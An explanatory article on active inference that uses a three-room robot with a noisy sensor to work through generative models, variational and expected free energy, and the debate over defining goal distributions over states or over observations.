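# Preferences over states and preferences over observations: how active inference agents encode goals

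## How an active inference agent models the world and plans

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action. It began in neuroscience, where it grew out of Karl Friston's free energy principle, and researchers now also use it to build artificial agents. An active inference agent uses a probabilistic model of its surroundings to infer what is probably happening and to predict what would follow from each course of action. It favours those whose predicted future is close to a preferred one. The preferred future is expressed as a probability distribution, which plays roughly the same role as the reward function in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. This distribution can be over observations, which are what the agent's sensors will deliver, or over states, which are the conditions in the world that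 the sensors respond to.

### A robot with an unreliable sensor

Most work on planning in active inference uses the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes stays where it is when it should move, and its sensors sometimes register a T-junction as an L-junction. Even with a map of the corridors, the robot does not know where on the map it is. "Partially observable" means that the sensors do not fully reveal the state of the world. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

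To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a robot moves between three rooms in a row, a kitchen, a hall and a study. The room it is in is the hidden state, s. At each time step a sensor reads "kitchen", "hall" or "study", and this reading is the observation, o (many papers say "outcome"). Four arrays, usually called A, B, C and D, describe the robot's problem. *pymdp*, a software library for building such agents (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), uses the same letters.

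A is the likelihood matrix. It holds P(o|s), the probability of each observation given each hidden state, with one column per state:

| Reading | Robot in kitchen | Robot in hall | Robot in study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kitchen" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "hall" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "study" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Only the columns have to sum to one. The sensor is least accurate in the study, where 30% of its readings are "kitchen".

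B is the transition model. It gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action, and has one table for each action. The robot can go left, go right or stay. A move to the next room succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A move against an end wall changes nothing, and "stay" always works.

D is the agent's belief about the first state before any reading arrives. If a robot is equally likely to have started in any of three rooms, its D is one third for each room.

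The preferred distribution, C, encodes the goal. If the robot should end up in the study, a designer might set C to 0.05 for the kitchen, 0.05 for the hall and 0.90 for the study. In *pymdp*, C has one entry per observation, so the 0.90 would apply to the reading "study" and not to the room. The library's default is a uniform C, which expresses no preference. Kaelbling and colleagues use a reward function instead of C, which assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

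### The world and the agent's model of it

A, B and D describe how the agent models the building, which may itself work differently. The generative process is whatever actually produces the observations, and the generative model is the agent's probabilistic account of that process. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) give the process its own rules for how states change and emit observations, and treat the agent's A and B as learned approximations of those rules.

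Heins and colleagues give a sample program in which the agent's model differs from its environment. The environment has three states, and in the third the observation is drawn at random from three equally likely values. The model's column for that state gives those values probabilities of about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45, so the agent treats a purely random signal as slightly informative. The program still runs, because it requires only that the environment accept the agent's actions and return observations that the model includes.

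The states in an agent's model do not have to match the states of its environment. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, note that the model usually has far fewer states than the environment. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, also allow for hidden states that do not exist in the outside world. A preference over hidden states is therefore a preference over states in the agent's model, and it concerns the real environment only as far as the model fits it.

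### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Two quantities from information theory carry most of the mathematics. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

H[P] = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

For two outcomes with probability 0.5 each, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325. It falls to zero when one outcome is certain. The columns of A have entropies of 0.639 for the kitchen and 0.898 for the study, and the difference measures how much worse the sensor is in the study.

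The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) ln (Q(x) / P(x))

Let Q give two outcomes 0.5 each and let P give them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL[Q ‖ P] = 0.5 ln (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.1) = 0.511. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the same pair, KL[P ‖ Q] is 0.368. KL[Q ‖ P] is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P. A goal that assigned zero probability to the hall would therefore put an infinite penalty on any plan with any chance of ending there. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their distributions so that every outcome has positive probability.

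### From a reading to a belief

Suppose the first reading is "kitchen". Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each room by the probability of that reading in that room, then rescales the products to sum to one. The result is 0.67 for the kitchen, 0.08 for the hall and 0.25 for the study. The study's probability is still 0.25 because the sensor often reads "kitchen" there.

With three rooms this is easy. For long sequences of states in a large model, the exact calculation sums over more combinations than any computer or brain can handle. Active inference turns the calculation into a search. The agent holds an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it so as to make a quantity called the variational free energy as small as possible:

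F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o|s)]

Here P(s) is the belief from before the reading, and E_Q is an average weighted by Q. Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study*, who use active inference to simulate people reading bar charts, call the two parts complexity and inaccuracy. Complexity is the distance the belief has moved from its starting point. Inaccuracy is high when the belief makes the actual reading improbable. Three possible responses to the reading "kitchen" show how they trade off (sums may be out by one in the last digit because of rounding):

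| Belief after the reading | Complexity | Inaccuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: one third each | 0 | 1.243 | 1.243 |
| Certain of the kitchen | 1.099 | 0.223 | 1.322 |
| Bayes' rule: 0.67, 0.08, 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.642 | 0.916 |

F is higher if the agent ignores the reading, which adds inaccuracy, or trusts it completely, which adds complexity. The Bayesian belief gives the lowest possible F, which equals −ln P(o), the "surprise" of the observation under the model. The model gave the reading "kitchen" a probability of 0.4, so the minimum here is −ln 0.4, or 0.916. In a large model the agent may have to search only among simplified beliefs, in which case F can stay above this minimum and the belief is an approximation. Minimising F therefore brings the belief close to the Bayesian one and gives an estimate of how well the model accounts for the sensor data.

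At later time steps the procedure is the same, except that P(s) is a prediction instead of D. The agent computes this prediction by passing its last belief through B for the action it has just taken. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of why this memory is useful. An agent moves along a row of four cells that all look the same except the third, which is the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent starts with equal belief in the three cells that look alike. It moves east, does not see the goal, and now has beliefs of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in the right-most cell, whereas an agent that used only its latest observation could not tell the three similar cells apart.

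### From beliefs to plans

A policy in active inference is a sequence of future actions, such as "right, right". In reinforcement learning, and in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper, the same word means a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The robot has three actions, so it has nine two-step policies. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Torresan and colleagues' agents, which have four actions and plan four steps, have 256 policies to evaluate. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, gives this growth as a reason to look for methods that do not list every policy.

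For each policy the agent makes two predictions. It first passes its present belief through B, once for every action, which gives the predictive distribution over states, Q(s|policy). For "right, right" the probabilities after the second move are 0.01 for the kitchen, 0.12 for the hall and 0.87 for the study. It then passes this result through A to get the predictive distribution over observations:

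Q(o|policy) = Σ P(o|s) Q(s|policy), summed over the states s

This comes to 0.28 for the reading "kitchen", 0.18 for "hall" and 0.54 for "study".

Next the agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, where lower is better. Variational free energy can't be used to score future outcomes because it requires an actual observation, so G uses predicted observations instead. G combines a distance from the goal with terms that deal with uncertainty. Because of the uncertainty terms, the agent may take extra steps to observe something before it commits to a course of action. The exact form of G depends on whether C is defined over states or observations.

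The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, making each policy's probability proportional to exp(−G). In a simplified example with only three policies, scores of 1.0 for "stay, stay", 1.3 for "right, right" and 1.3 for "right, stay" give probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

The robot still needs a rule for turning these policy probabilities into an action. Van Oostrum and colleagues describe an agent that draws a policy at random according to the probabilities, carries out its first action and discards the rest. Da Costa and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action, and the agent takes the action with the largest total. Under this second rule, the robot in the example goes right even though "stay, stay" is the most probable single policy, because the two policies that begin with "right" have a combined probability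 of 0.60. Some of Torresan and colleagues' agents, which had to cross a grid of nine tiles, did not rate any of the successful routes as clearly more probable than the failing ones. They still reached the goal most of the time, which Torresan and colleagues attribute to adding up the probabilities in this way.

After acting, the agent receives a new observation and repeats the cycle of inferring the state, predicting under each policy, scoring the policies and acting. It can also revise A and B from experience, but more slowly. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) acknowledges that active inference usually uses one free energy for perception and another for action, but proposes a single Kullback-Leibler criterion for both.

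### Preferred states or preferred observations

The agent generally does not learn C, so someone has to supply it, and it matters whether that person means it to describe rooms or readings. The earlier goal assigns 0.05 to the kitchen, 0.05 to the hall and 0.90 to the study. If these numbers describe rooms, the policy "right, right" comes close to the goal, with a divergence of the predicted states from C of only 0.07. If they describe readings, the divergence for the same policy is 0.44. No policy could make the predicted readings match C, because even a robot that is certain to be in the study gets the reading "study" only six times in ten.

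Da Costa and colleagues note in a figure caption that preferences "may be specified either in terms of states or outcomes". Their main formula for G compares predicted states with preferred states. Heins and colleagues, van Oostrum and colleagues and Goldwyn and colleagues all place the preferred distribution over observations. Waldeck's model can include one preferred distribution over states and another over observations. Torresan and colleagues tie the choice to the task, placing preferences over observations in partially observable problems and over states in fully observable ones. They remark that how to specify the preferred distribution has received "hardly any attention".

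In this literature, C can mean either a distribution over observations, C_o, or a distribution over hidden states, C_s. Both can express what sounds like the same goal, that the robot should be in the study. The open question is when they lead the agent to the same plan and which one a designer should specify.

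## Why a preferred distribution is not a prediction

A robot whose C_o gives the reading "study" a probability of 0.9 need not expect to get that reading nine times in ten. C is easy to mistake for a prediction because it consists of probabilities and much of the literature describes it in predictive terms. Papers call these probabilities "prior preferences" or even prior beliefs, and they often write C_o as P(o), which is also the usual symbol for the probability that a model gives to an observation.

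The three-room robot has several other distributions over the same three names, and all of them differ from its goal:

| Distribution | Kitchen | Hall | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief D, over rooms | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Marginal P(o), over readings, before any reading arrives | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Predictive distribution Q(o\|policy) for "right, right", after the reading "kitchen" | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
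| Steady state of the readings if the robot always goes right | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Preferred distribution C_o | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Multiplying A by D gives P(o), the marginal probability of each reading. The predictive distribution also depends on the first reading and the policy. The steady state is the long-run distribution of readings. For example, a robot that always goes right eventually reaches the study and stays there, so its readings then follow the probabilities in the study's column of A.

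Evidence can show that any of these four is wrong. If the robot turns out to start every day in the kitchen, a probability of one third for each room was a bad initial belief. No reading could show that 0.90 is wrong in the same way, because the designer chose that number to express what they want.

### Why the literature writes goals as P(o)

The notation comes from the free energy principle, according to which living things persist by keeping their surprise, −ln P(o), low. An agent can do this by changing its beliefs to fit its observations or by acting so that its observations fit its beliefs. If action makes predictions come true, the theory can represent a goal as a prediction. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, give the example of people who shop for ingredients because they believe they will later eat dinner. Da Costa and colleagues describe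 an "optimism bias" in the agent's model, which makes preferred sensations more probable. *Scaling active inference* (2019) also places the agent's goals inside its generative model.

Parr and Friston at first go further and identify preferences with model evidence. They write the expected free energy as

G = −E[ln P(s|o) − ln Q(s|policy)] − E[ln P(o)]

where E averages over the states and observations that the agent predicts under the policy. The first term favours policies whose observations would tell the agent something about the hidden states. The second favours policies that lead to preferred observations, and Parr and Friston call the preference in it "the same as the evidence" for a model. Model evidence is P(o) in the ordinary sense, the probability that a model gives to the data, and statisticians use it to compare models. On this view, an agent that pursues its preferred observations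 is collecting support for its own model. Parr and Friston borrow the image of a "crooked scientist", who designs experiments to confirm what they already believe.

The robot's numbers don't fit this equation. Its model predicts the reading "study" with probability 0.27, but its goal assigns the same reading 0.90. No initial belief about the rooms could raise that prediction above 0.60, which is how often the sensor is right in the study.

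Parr and Friston drop the equation later in the same paper, when they introduce a second formulation called generalised free energy. It treats future observations as hidden variables that the agent has beliefs about. Preferences become a separate factor that multiplies the likelihood in the generative model. This factor "can no longer be interpreted as model evidence", and it pulls the agent's beliefs about the future towards preferred outcomes.

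"Generalised free energy and active inference" compares the two formulations in a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the centre and does not know whether the reward is in the left or right arm. It cannot leave either arm once it has entered, and even the correct one delivers the reward only 90% of the time. A third arm contains a cue that shows which side is correct. Both versions of the agent visited the cue first and then went to the reward. At the start, however, the agent with ordinary expected free energy believed that it would stay in the cue arm, whereas the agent with generalised free energy believed that it would finish in one of the arms that might hold the reward. In this small task, at least, an agent could pursue a goal successfully without first believing that it would reach it.

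### How the goal can cancel out

The formula for G above depends on splitting the joint probability P(o,s) into P(s|o) and P(o), and reading P(o) as the preferences. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, examines two ways to justify this. If P(o,s) is the agent's ordinary model, P(o) is that model's marginal, and the agent can prefer only the observations it already expects. If P(o,s) instead contains the preferences, P(s|o) contains them too, and the derivation works only if this posterior equals the ordinary model's posterior.

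Champion and colleagues prove in an appendix what that second assumption costs. Let P be the ordinary model, with P(s) = D, and let T be the distribution that contains the preferences, with T(s) = C_s. Suppose that the two share a likelihood, so that T(o|s) = P(o|s), and also a posterior, so that T(s|o) = P(s|o). The proof then runs as follows:

1. Start from the shared posterior: P(s|o) = T(s|o).
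2. Expand both sides with Bayes' rule: P(o|s) P(s) / P(o) = T(o|s) T(s) / T(o).
3. Replace T(o|s) with P(o|s), since the likelihoods are equal: P(o|s) P(s) / P(o) = P(o|s) T(s) / T(o).
4. Cancel P(o|s): P(s) / P(o) = T(s) / T(o).
5. Multiply both sides by P(o): P(s) = [P(o) / T(o)] T(s).
6. For any one observation, P(o) / T(o) is a single number that is the same for every state, so P(s) is proportional to T(s).
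7. Both distributions sum to one, so that number must be 1. Therefore P(s) = T(s), or D = C_s.

The preferred states are now just the states the agent expected before it had any evidence. For the robot, C_s would have to assign a probability of one third to each room, so the robot would not prefer any room over another.

With the robot's actual goal, the two posteriors are far apart. After the reading "kitchen", its ordinary belief is 0.67 for the kitchen and 0.25 for the study. Replacing D with C_s in the same calculation gives 0.13 for the kitchen and 0.86 for the study. A robot that used the second result as its belief would think it was probably in the study because it wanted to be there.

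Step 4 requires P(o|s) to be positive, which holds for the robot because every reading is possible in every room. The proof fails under the identity mapping, in which each state always produces its own observation. The observation then reveals the state regardless of the agent's prior beliefs or preferences, so the posteriors are equal even when D and C_s differ.

According to Champion and colleagues, the problem seems to affect only older presentations of the theory. Later ones, such as the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, drop the shared posterior and keep the shared likelihood. Keeping the likelihood makes sense for the robot, because a preference for the study does not change how the sensor works there. The shared likelihood still restricts which preferences over observations can accompany preferences over states, since C_o must equal A C_s.

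*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* criticises the same derivation for a related reason. It finds that the usual formula for G relies on two approximations. The first is that a future observation would not change the agent's belief about the state. The second is that the model's joint distribution can be built from the agent's predicted posterior and the preferred P(o). If both held exactly, states and observations would be independent and no observation could be informative, even though researchers value the formula largely because it rewards informative observations.

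### Separate forecasts and targets

The solution is to give predictions and preferences separate distributions. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the actual distribution of everything the agent senses, infers and does from a target distribution. The agent tries to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the actual distribution from the target. This does not completely separate goals from beliefs, because the agent also uses the target as its model for interpreting its inputs.

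Champion and colleagues adopt the idea of a target distribution and add a forecast distribution. The forecast starts from the agent's current belief about the state and assumes that A and B will continue to hold. For the robot, the forecast consists of the predictive distributions Q(s|policy) and Q(o|policy), and the target consists of C_s and the likelihood A. Bayes' rule is valid only within a single distribution, but some earlier derivations applied it to a mixture of several. Champion and colleagues apply it within the forecast and calculate information gain from the forecast alone, so the agent's preferences cannot count as something it has learned.

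If the robot's wheels begin to slip and a move succeeds only half the time, the forecast probability that "right, right" ends in the study falls from 0.87 to 0.48, but the target stays at 0.90. If the designer instead decides the robot should go to the kitchen, the target changes and the forecast for each policy stays the same.

A similar dispute exists about human minds. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* distinguishes belief-like states, which should change to fit the world, from desire-like states, which are satisfied when the world changes to fit them. Theories that explain behaviour with a single predictive model give up this distinction. According to *Active inference and speech motor control*, this creates a practical problem, because a speaker needs a belief about where the tongue is and, at the same time, a goal for where it should go. In the single-prediction account,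 the brain turns a prediction into a goal by giving it more weight and sensory feedback less, but people use that feedback to correct their movements as they make them. This problem does not arise for an agent that stores C separately from Q. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) defends a predictive account of desire in which the brain gives certain predictions, called "first priors", priority over the rest.

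### The dark room

If goals were only predictions, an agent could satisfy them easily. Few places are as predictable as a dark, silent room, so an agent that only avoids surprise should find one and stay there. But animals play and explore. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between its authors, who are respectively a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

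Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. Suppose an animal's model gives "dark" a probability of 0.1, and "bright" and "noisy" 0.45 each. Outdoors, where bright and noisy moments are equally common, the observations have an entropy of 0.69 and an average surprise of −ln 0.45, or 0.80. In the dark room the entropy is zero because nothing varies, but every moment has a surprise of −ln 0.1, or 2.30, so the animal should leave. For a cave animal whose model gives "dark" a probability of 0.9, the surprise is only 0.11, so it should stay. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar argument about planning, in which a person's preferences lead them to avoid long periods in the dark, although a bat's might not.

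This reply answers the objection as stated, but only if the model contains the right probabilities. Thornton argues that if a theorist can choose the model freely, the claim that agents reduce surprise becomes true by definition. If the model contains only the frequencies of past sensations, the claim is no longer true by definition, but it again implies that the agent will seek out a dark room. In Friston and colleagues' account of the exchange, Friston accepts that the claim is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, that organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. Clark sees more value in the principle than Thornton does, but doubts that it can explain the particular habits of human minds without much help.

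Thornton has the stronger argument about goals. The 0.1 for "dark" cannot be just a record of experience. If it were, an animal shut in a dark room for a month would raise the number to match what it saw and become content to stay. For the number to keep driving the animal out, something other than the animal's observations must keep it low.

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) use a simulated agent to reach a compatible conclusion. They attribute the dark room paradox mainly to the old belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. In *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019), they argue that a generative model need not be accurate and that active inference is about acting to meet goals. If accuracy does not determine the model, the goal is an added input, whether it comes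 from evolution or an engineer. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) allows for this, describing users who encode an agent's goals in its world model.

"Optimism" is also a doubtful name for this input. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that, by the same standard, an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be "optimistic" about sitting in the dark.

### Preferences as a steady state

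One proposal is that a living thing's preferred distribution comes from the pattern of life that keeps it alive. Parr and Friston start by observing that organisms spend most of their time in a small fraction of their possible states. In statistical physics, such an organism is said to be in a non-equilibrium steady state, which means that energy and matter keep flowing through it but the distribution over its states stays much the same. A healthy human body, for example, is usually at about 37°C, which is both the temperature it usually senses and the one it acts to maintain. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* describes an agent that predicts that its future sensations will come from this steady-state distribution and then acts to fulfil the prediction, without needing a separate concept of a goal or a reward. On this reading, the preferred distribution, the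 marginal P(o) and the steady state are all the same distribution, so it makes sense to equate preference with evidence.

Champion and colleagues accept that the marginal and the target might coincide for a system in its steady state, but point out that an active inference agent is not always in its steady state. Someone with a fever of 40°C should predict another high temperature a minute from now while still preferring 37°C. The steady-state distribution doesn't describe how to get from 40°C to 37°C either. It treats successive moments as independent, as *First Principles* notes, so the agent also needs a model of how states change.

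The physical argument for the steady-state reading also applies only to a narrow range of systems. Champion and colleagues discuss a 2023 derivation by Friston and others that unifies the different versions of expected free energy, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuations and almost no uncertainty in sensing. The robot's sensor in the study is far too unreliable to meet this condition, since it is wrong 40% of the time.

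Almost any settled behaviour can also be described as a preference. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can describe any converged system trivially, by taking its actual distribution as the target. Suppose a fault makes the three-room robot go left whatever action it selects. It will settle in the kitchen. Under the steady-state reading, the kitchen would be its preferred room, although the designer's C still assigns 0.90 to the study.

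## Preferences over observations

A designer who keeps the goal separate from the agent's predictions can define the goal over sensor readings. The three-room robot's C_o then assigns 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 to the readings "kitchen", "hall" and "study", and contains no information about the rooms themselves.

### The score and its two forms

With preferences over observations, the expected free energy of a policy is

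G_o = KL[Q(o|policy) ‖ C_o] + E_Q(s|policy)[H[P(o|s)]]

The first term is the risk, which measures how far the predicted readings are from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity, which averages the entropies of the columns of A, weighting each column by the probability that the policy leads to its state. A low G_o therefore requires predicted readings close to the preferred ones, and G_o is lower when the policy leads to states where the sensor is reliable.

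Take the policy "right, right" after a first reading of "kitchen". An agent would normally add up the scores of all future steps, but to keep the example short, only the situation after the second move counts here. The robot predicts the readings "kitchen", "hall" and "study" with probabilities 0.279, 0.185 and 0.536, so

risk = 0.279 ln (0.279/0.05) + 0.185 ln (0.185/0.05) + 0.536 ln (0.536/0.90) = 0.444

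It has a probability of 0.8725 of being in the study, where the sensor's entropy is 0.898, and 0.1275 of being in one of the other rooms, where it is 0.639:

ambiguity = 0.8725 × 0.898 + 0.1275 × 0.639 = 0.865

Together they give a G_o of 1.308 (here and below, rounding can shift the last digit by one).

Many papers write the same score as minus the information gain minus the pragmatic value. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion and colleagues prove that the two forms are equal. Their proof starts from the second form, but it also works in the other direction:

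1. Write both terms as averages over the pairs of state and observation that the agent predicts, with Q(o,s|policy) = P(o|s) Q(s|policy):
G_o = E[ln Q(o|policy) − ln C_o(o)] − E[ln P(o|s)]
2. Group the parts that do not involve the goal:
G_o = E[ln (Q(o|policy) / P(o|s))] − E[ln C_o(o)]
3. Apply Bayes' rule to the predictions and rearrange it. This gives the only identity that the proof needs:
Q(s|policy) / Q(s|o,policy) = Q(o|policy) / P(o|s)
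4. Use it to replace the ratio in step 2:
G_o = E[ln (Q(s|policy) / Q(s|o,policy))] − E[ln C_o(o)]
5. Turn the fraction upside down, which changes the sign of its logarithm. The average is now a Kullback-Leibler divergence:
G_o = −E_Q(o|policy)[KL[Q(s|o,policy) ‖ Q(s|policy)]] − E_Q(o|policy)[ln C_o(o)]

The first average in step 5 is the information gain, which measures how far the next observation would move the agent's beliefs about the state. The second is the pragmatic value. Papers also call the first epistemic or intrinsic value, and the second extrinsic value or expected utility. The derivation never changes C_o, so the two forms agree for any preferred distribution that gives every reading a positive probability.

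Here are both forms for three of the robot's policies:

| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Pragmatic value | G_o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1.420 | 0.704 | 0.222 | −2.345 | 2.124 |
| right, stay | 1.219 | 0.723 | 0.295 | −2.237 | 1.942 |
| right, right | 0.444 | 0.865 | 0.137 | −1.446 | 1.308 |

In each row, G_o equals risk plus ambiguity, and it also equals the negative of the sum of information gain and pragmatic value. "Right, right" has the best score of the three even though it provides the least information. It takes the robot to the room with the worst sensor, but it also makes the reading "study" much more likely.

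Low ambiguity and high information gain are different. "Right, stay" has both more ambiguity and more information gain than "stay, stay". Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted readings minus the ambiguity, so it is highest when the robot cannot predict which reading it will get but would learn a lot about its location from any reading.

Champion and colleagues object that nobody has derived G_o from a more basic principle, so the case for it rests on the intuitive appeal of its parts. The corresponding score with preferences over states does have a derivation.

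### What this means for planning

An agent that uses G_o needs A and B to predict its observations and C_o to judge them, but it does not need to know which states are good. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2021) gives the example of Bob, an agent whose stomach is either full or empty. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin. Bob cannot observe his stomach directly, but his brain can monitor the ghrelin in his blood, and he prefers to observe low levels of it. He still has to infer the state of his stomach to choose between eating and sleeping. He values a full stomach only because it predicts low ghrelin, and he would value low ghrelin equally if it had some other cause.

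How strongly information gain encourages an agent to look before it acts depends on the sensor model. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) discusses a common class of continuous models in which the information gain is the same for every policy. In these models, actions shift the state by a fixed amount and the noise always has the same Gaussian distribution. In Corva's example, an agent whose position on a line is uncertain can stay near 0 or move to around 2. Its predicted position has a variance of 2 in both cases. If the sensor noise has a fixed variance of 1, the information gain is ½ ln (1 + 2/1), or 0.55 nats, for both actions, so it cannot affect the choice. If the noise variance is instead 1 + x² at position x, it is 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2. Staying still gains 0.55 nats, but moving gains only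 ½ ln (1 + 2/5), or 0.17 nats.

The robot's sensor is also more reliable in some rooms than in others, so its policies differ in information gain. An engineer who gives a robot the same sensor noise everywhere, perhaps for convenience, may unintentionally remove its tendency to seek information.

### Matching a distribution or maximising a value

An agent that only maximised pragmatic value would choose the policy with the highest average ln C_o, so it would get the most preferred reading every time if it could. Minimising G_o can lead to a different choice because risk is a divergence, which reaches zero only when the predicted readings have the same spread as C_o.

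Suppose a designer gives the reading "kitchen" a preference of 0.7 and "study" 0.3, and leaves the hall out of the problem. The robot can choose between three policies:

| Where the policy leads | Risk | Ambiguity | G_o | Pragmatic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the kitchen, with a perfect sensor | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 | −0.357 |
| The kitchen 70% of the time and the study 30%, with a perfect sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.611 |
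| A single room where the sensor reads "kitchen" 70% of the time and "study" 30% | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | −0.611 |

An agent that maximised pragmatic value would always go to the kitchen. Under G_o, the best policy is the one that sometimes ends in the study, because its readings match the target exactly. The policy with the noisy sensor produces the same mixture of readings but gets the worst score, because its readings vary only through noise and reveal nothing about the state. So G_o rewards a spread of readings only to the extent that the readings are informative.

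This is useful if the designer wants a spread, for example so that a patrol robot divides its time between rooms. It is a problem if the designer chose 0.7 and 0.3 only to rank the kitchen above the study. The designer can fix this by making C_o more concentrated. With preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, G_o is 0.010 for always going to the kitchen and 0.778 for the 70/30 mixture, so the agent chooses the kitchen. Torresan and colleagues call a concentrated preference a "hard" goal and a more even one a "soft" goal. C_o therefore determines both how the outcomes rank and how much deviation from the best one the agent will accept.

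### C_o in papers and software

*Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), by Friston, Rigoli and others, and *Active Inference: A Process Theory* (2017) both define preferences over outcomes, as does much later work. *EcoNet* (2025), which describes agents that manage household energy, gives both forms of G_o and writes the preferred distribution as p(o|C), where C is a vector of preferences. This notation is clearer than the P(o) used in some older papers. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) defines preferences over sensor states and allows them to change over time. It calls preferences over hidden states "sometimes convenient", particularly when the designer already knows part of the environment's state space.

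Software, including *pymdp*, also tends to define preferences over observations. *Normative active inference* (2025), which applies the theory to AI governance, uses routines from the academic toolbox SPM12. The user supplies A and C, and the risk compares predicted outcomes with preferred ones.

Most agents have more than one sense, and a designer may care about only some of them. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2022), in *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference*, divide the observations into groups and give each group its own preferred distribution. The total risk is the sum of the groups' risks, and the total ambiguity is the sum over the individual observations. They test the method on a task in which the agent moves a shape to a corner of an image, bottom-left for squares and bottom-right for ellipses and hearts. The agent receives five separate observations rather than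 pixels: the shape, its size, its orientation, and its horizontal and vertical position. The correct corner depends on the shape, so one preferred distribution covers the shape and both coordinates together. Size and orientation are irrelevant to the task.

For an irrelevant observation, the method sets the preferred distribution equal to the predicted one, which amounts to "liking whatever we predict will happen". The risk for that observation is then always zero. A uniform C_o has a different effect. If the three-room robot has a uniform C_o, the pragmatic value is the same for every policy, so only the information gain can separate them. Of the three policies in the earlier table, the robot would choose "right, stay", because it is trying to find out where it is. If C_o instead equals the prediction for each policy, only the ambiguity remains, and the robot would choose "stay, stay", because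 it is only looking for a place with a clear sensor. The uniform distribution therefore suits a designer who wants an agent to be indifferent to a sense but still curious about it.

Splitting observations and states into smaller parts makes large problems manageable. The task has 760,320 combinations of state, and a single table would need an entry for each one. At the finest resolution, the agent solved 72% of the task with 50 planning iterations per action, 77% with 100 and all of it with 150. With 150 iterations, each simulation took 2.559 seconds on average. An earlier version with a single combined state solved 98.6% in 17.5 seconds, at a coarser resolution. These figures are evidence that the method is efficient, but they provide little evidence about whether preferences should be over states or observations, because each hidden state in this task has its own matching observation.

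### Goals shown as images

A practical advantage of C_o is that a designer can specify a goal by example. To ask a robot for a tidy table, they can photograph a tidy table and centre C_o on the photograph. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of active inference with deep learning, notes that this requires only "snapshots" of the environment in the right condition. Specifying goals this way avoids a difficulty with models in which a neural network learns its own hidden states from data. Champion and colleagues point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that such states may be hard to interpret, so a designer may not know which of them correspond to the goal. A designer can also set a preference over observations before the agent has learned any states. Many active inference papers avoid the issue by treating a reward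 signal as one more observation.

Despite these advantages, the survey found that artificial agents had rarely used preferences over observations, because high-dimensional observations such as images are hard to match. The usual model of an image treats each pixel as an independent Gaussian variable with a fixed spread. The log probability then depends on the squared differences between the predicted and goal images, summed over all pixels with equal weight. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a ball that covers 20 pixels takes up less than half a percent of the area. A prediction without the ball could therefore match the goal image almost perfectly, even if the task was to fetch the ball.

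Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how many actions an agent still needs to reach its goal. *Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) gives the example of a goal behind a door. An agent in front of the closed door may be only one action away, even though what it sees is very different from the goal image.

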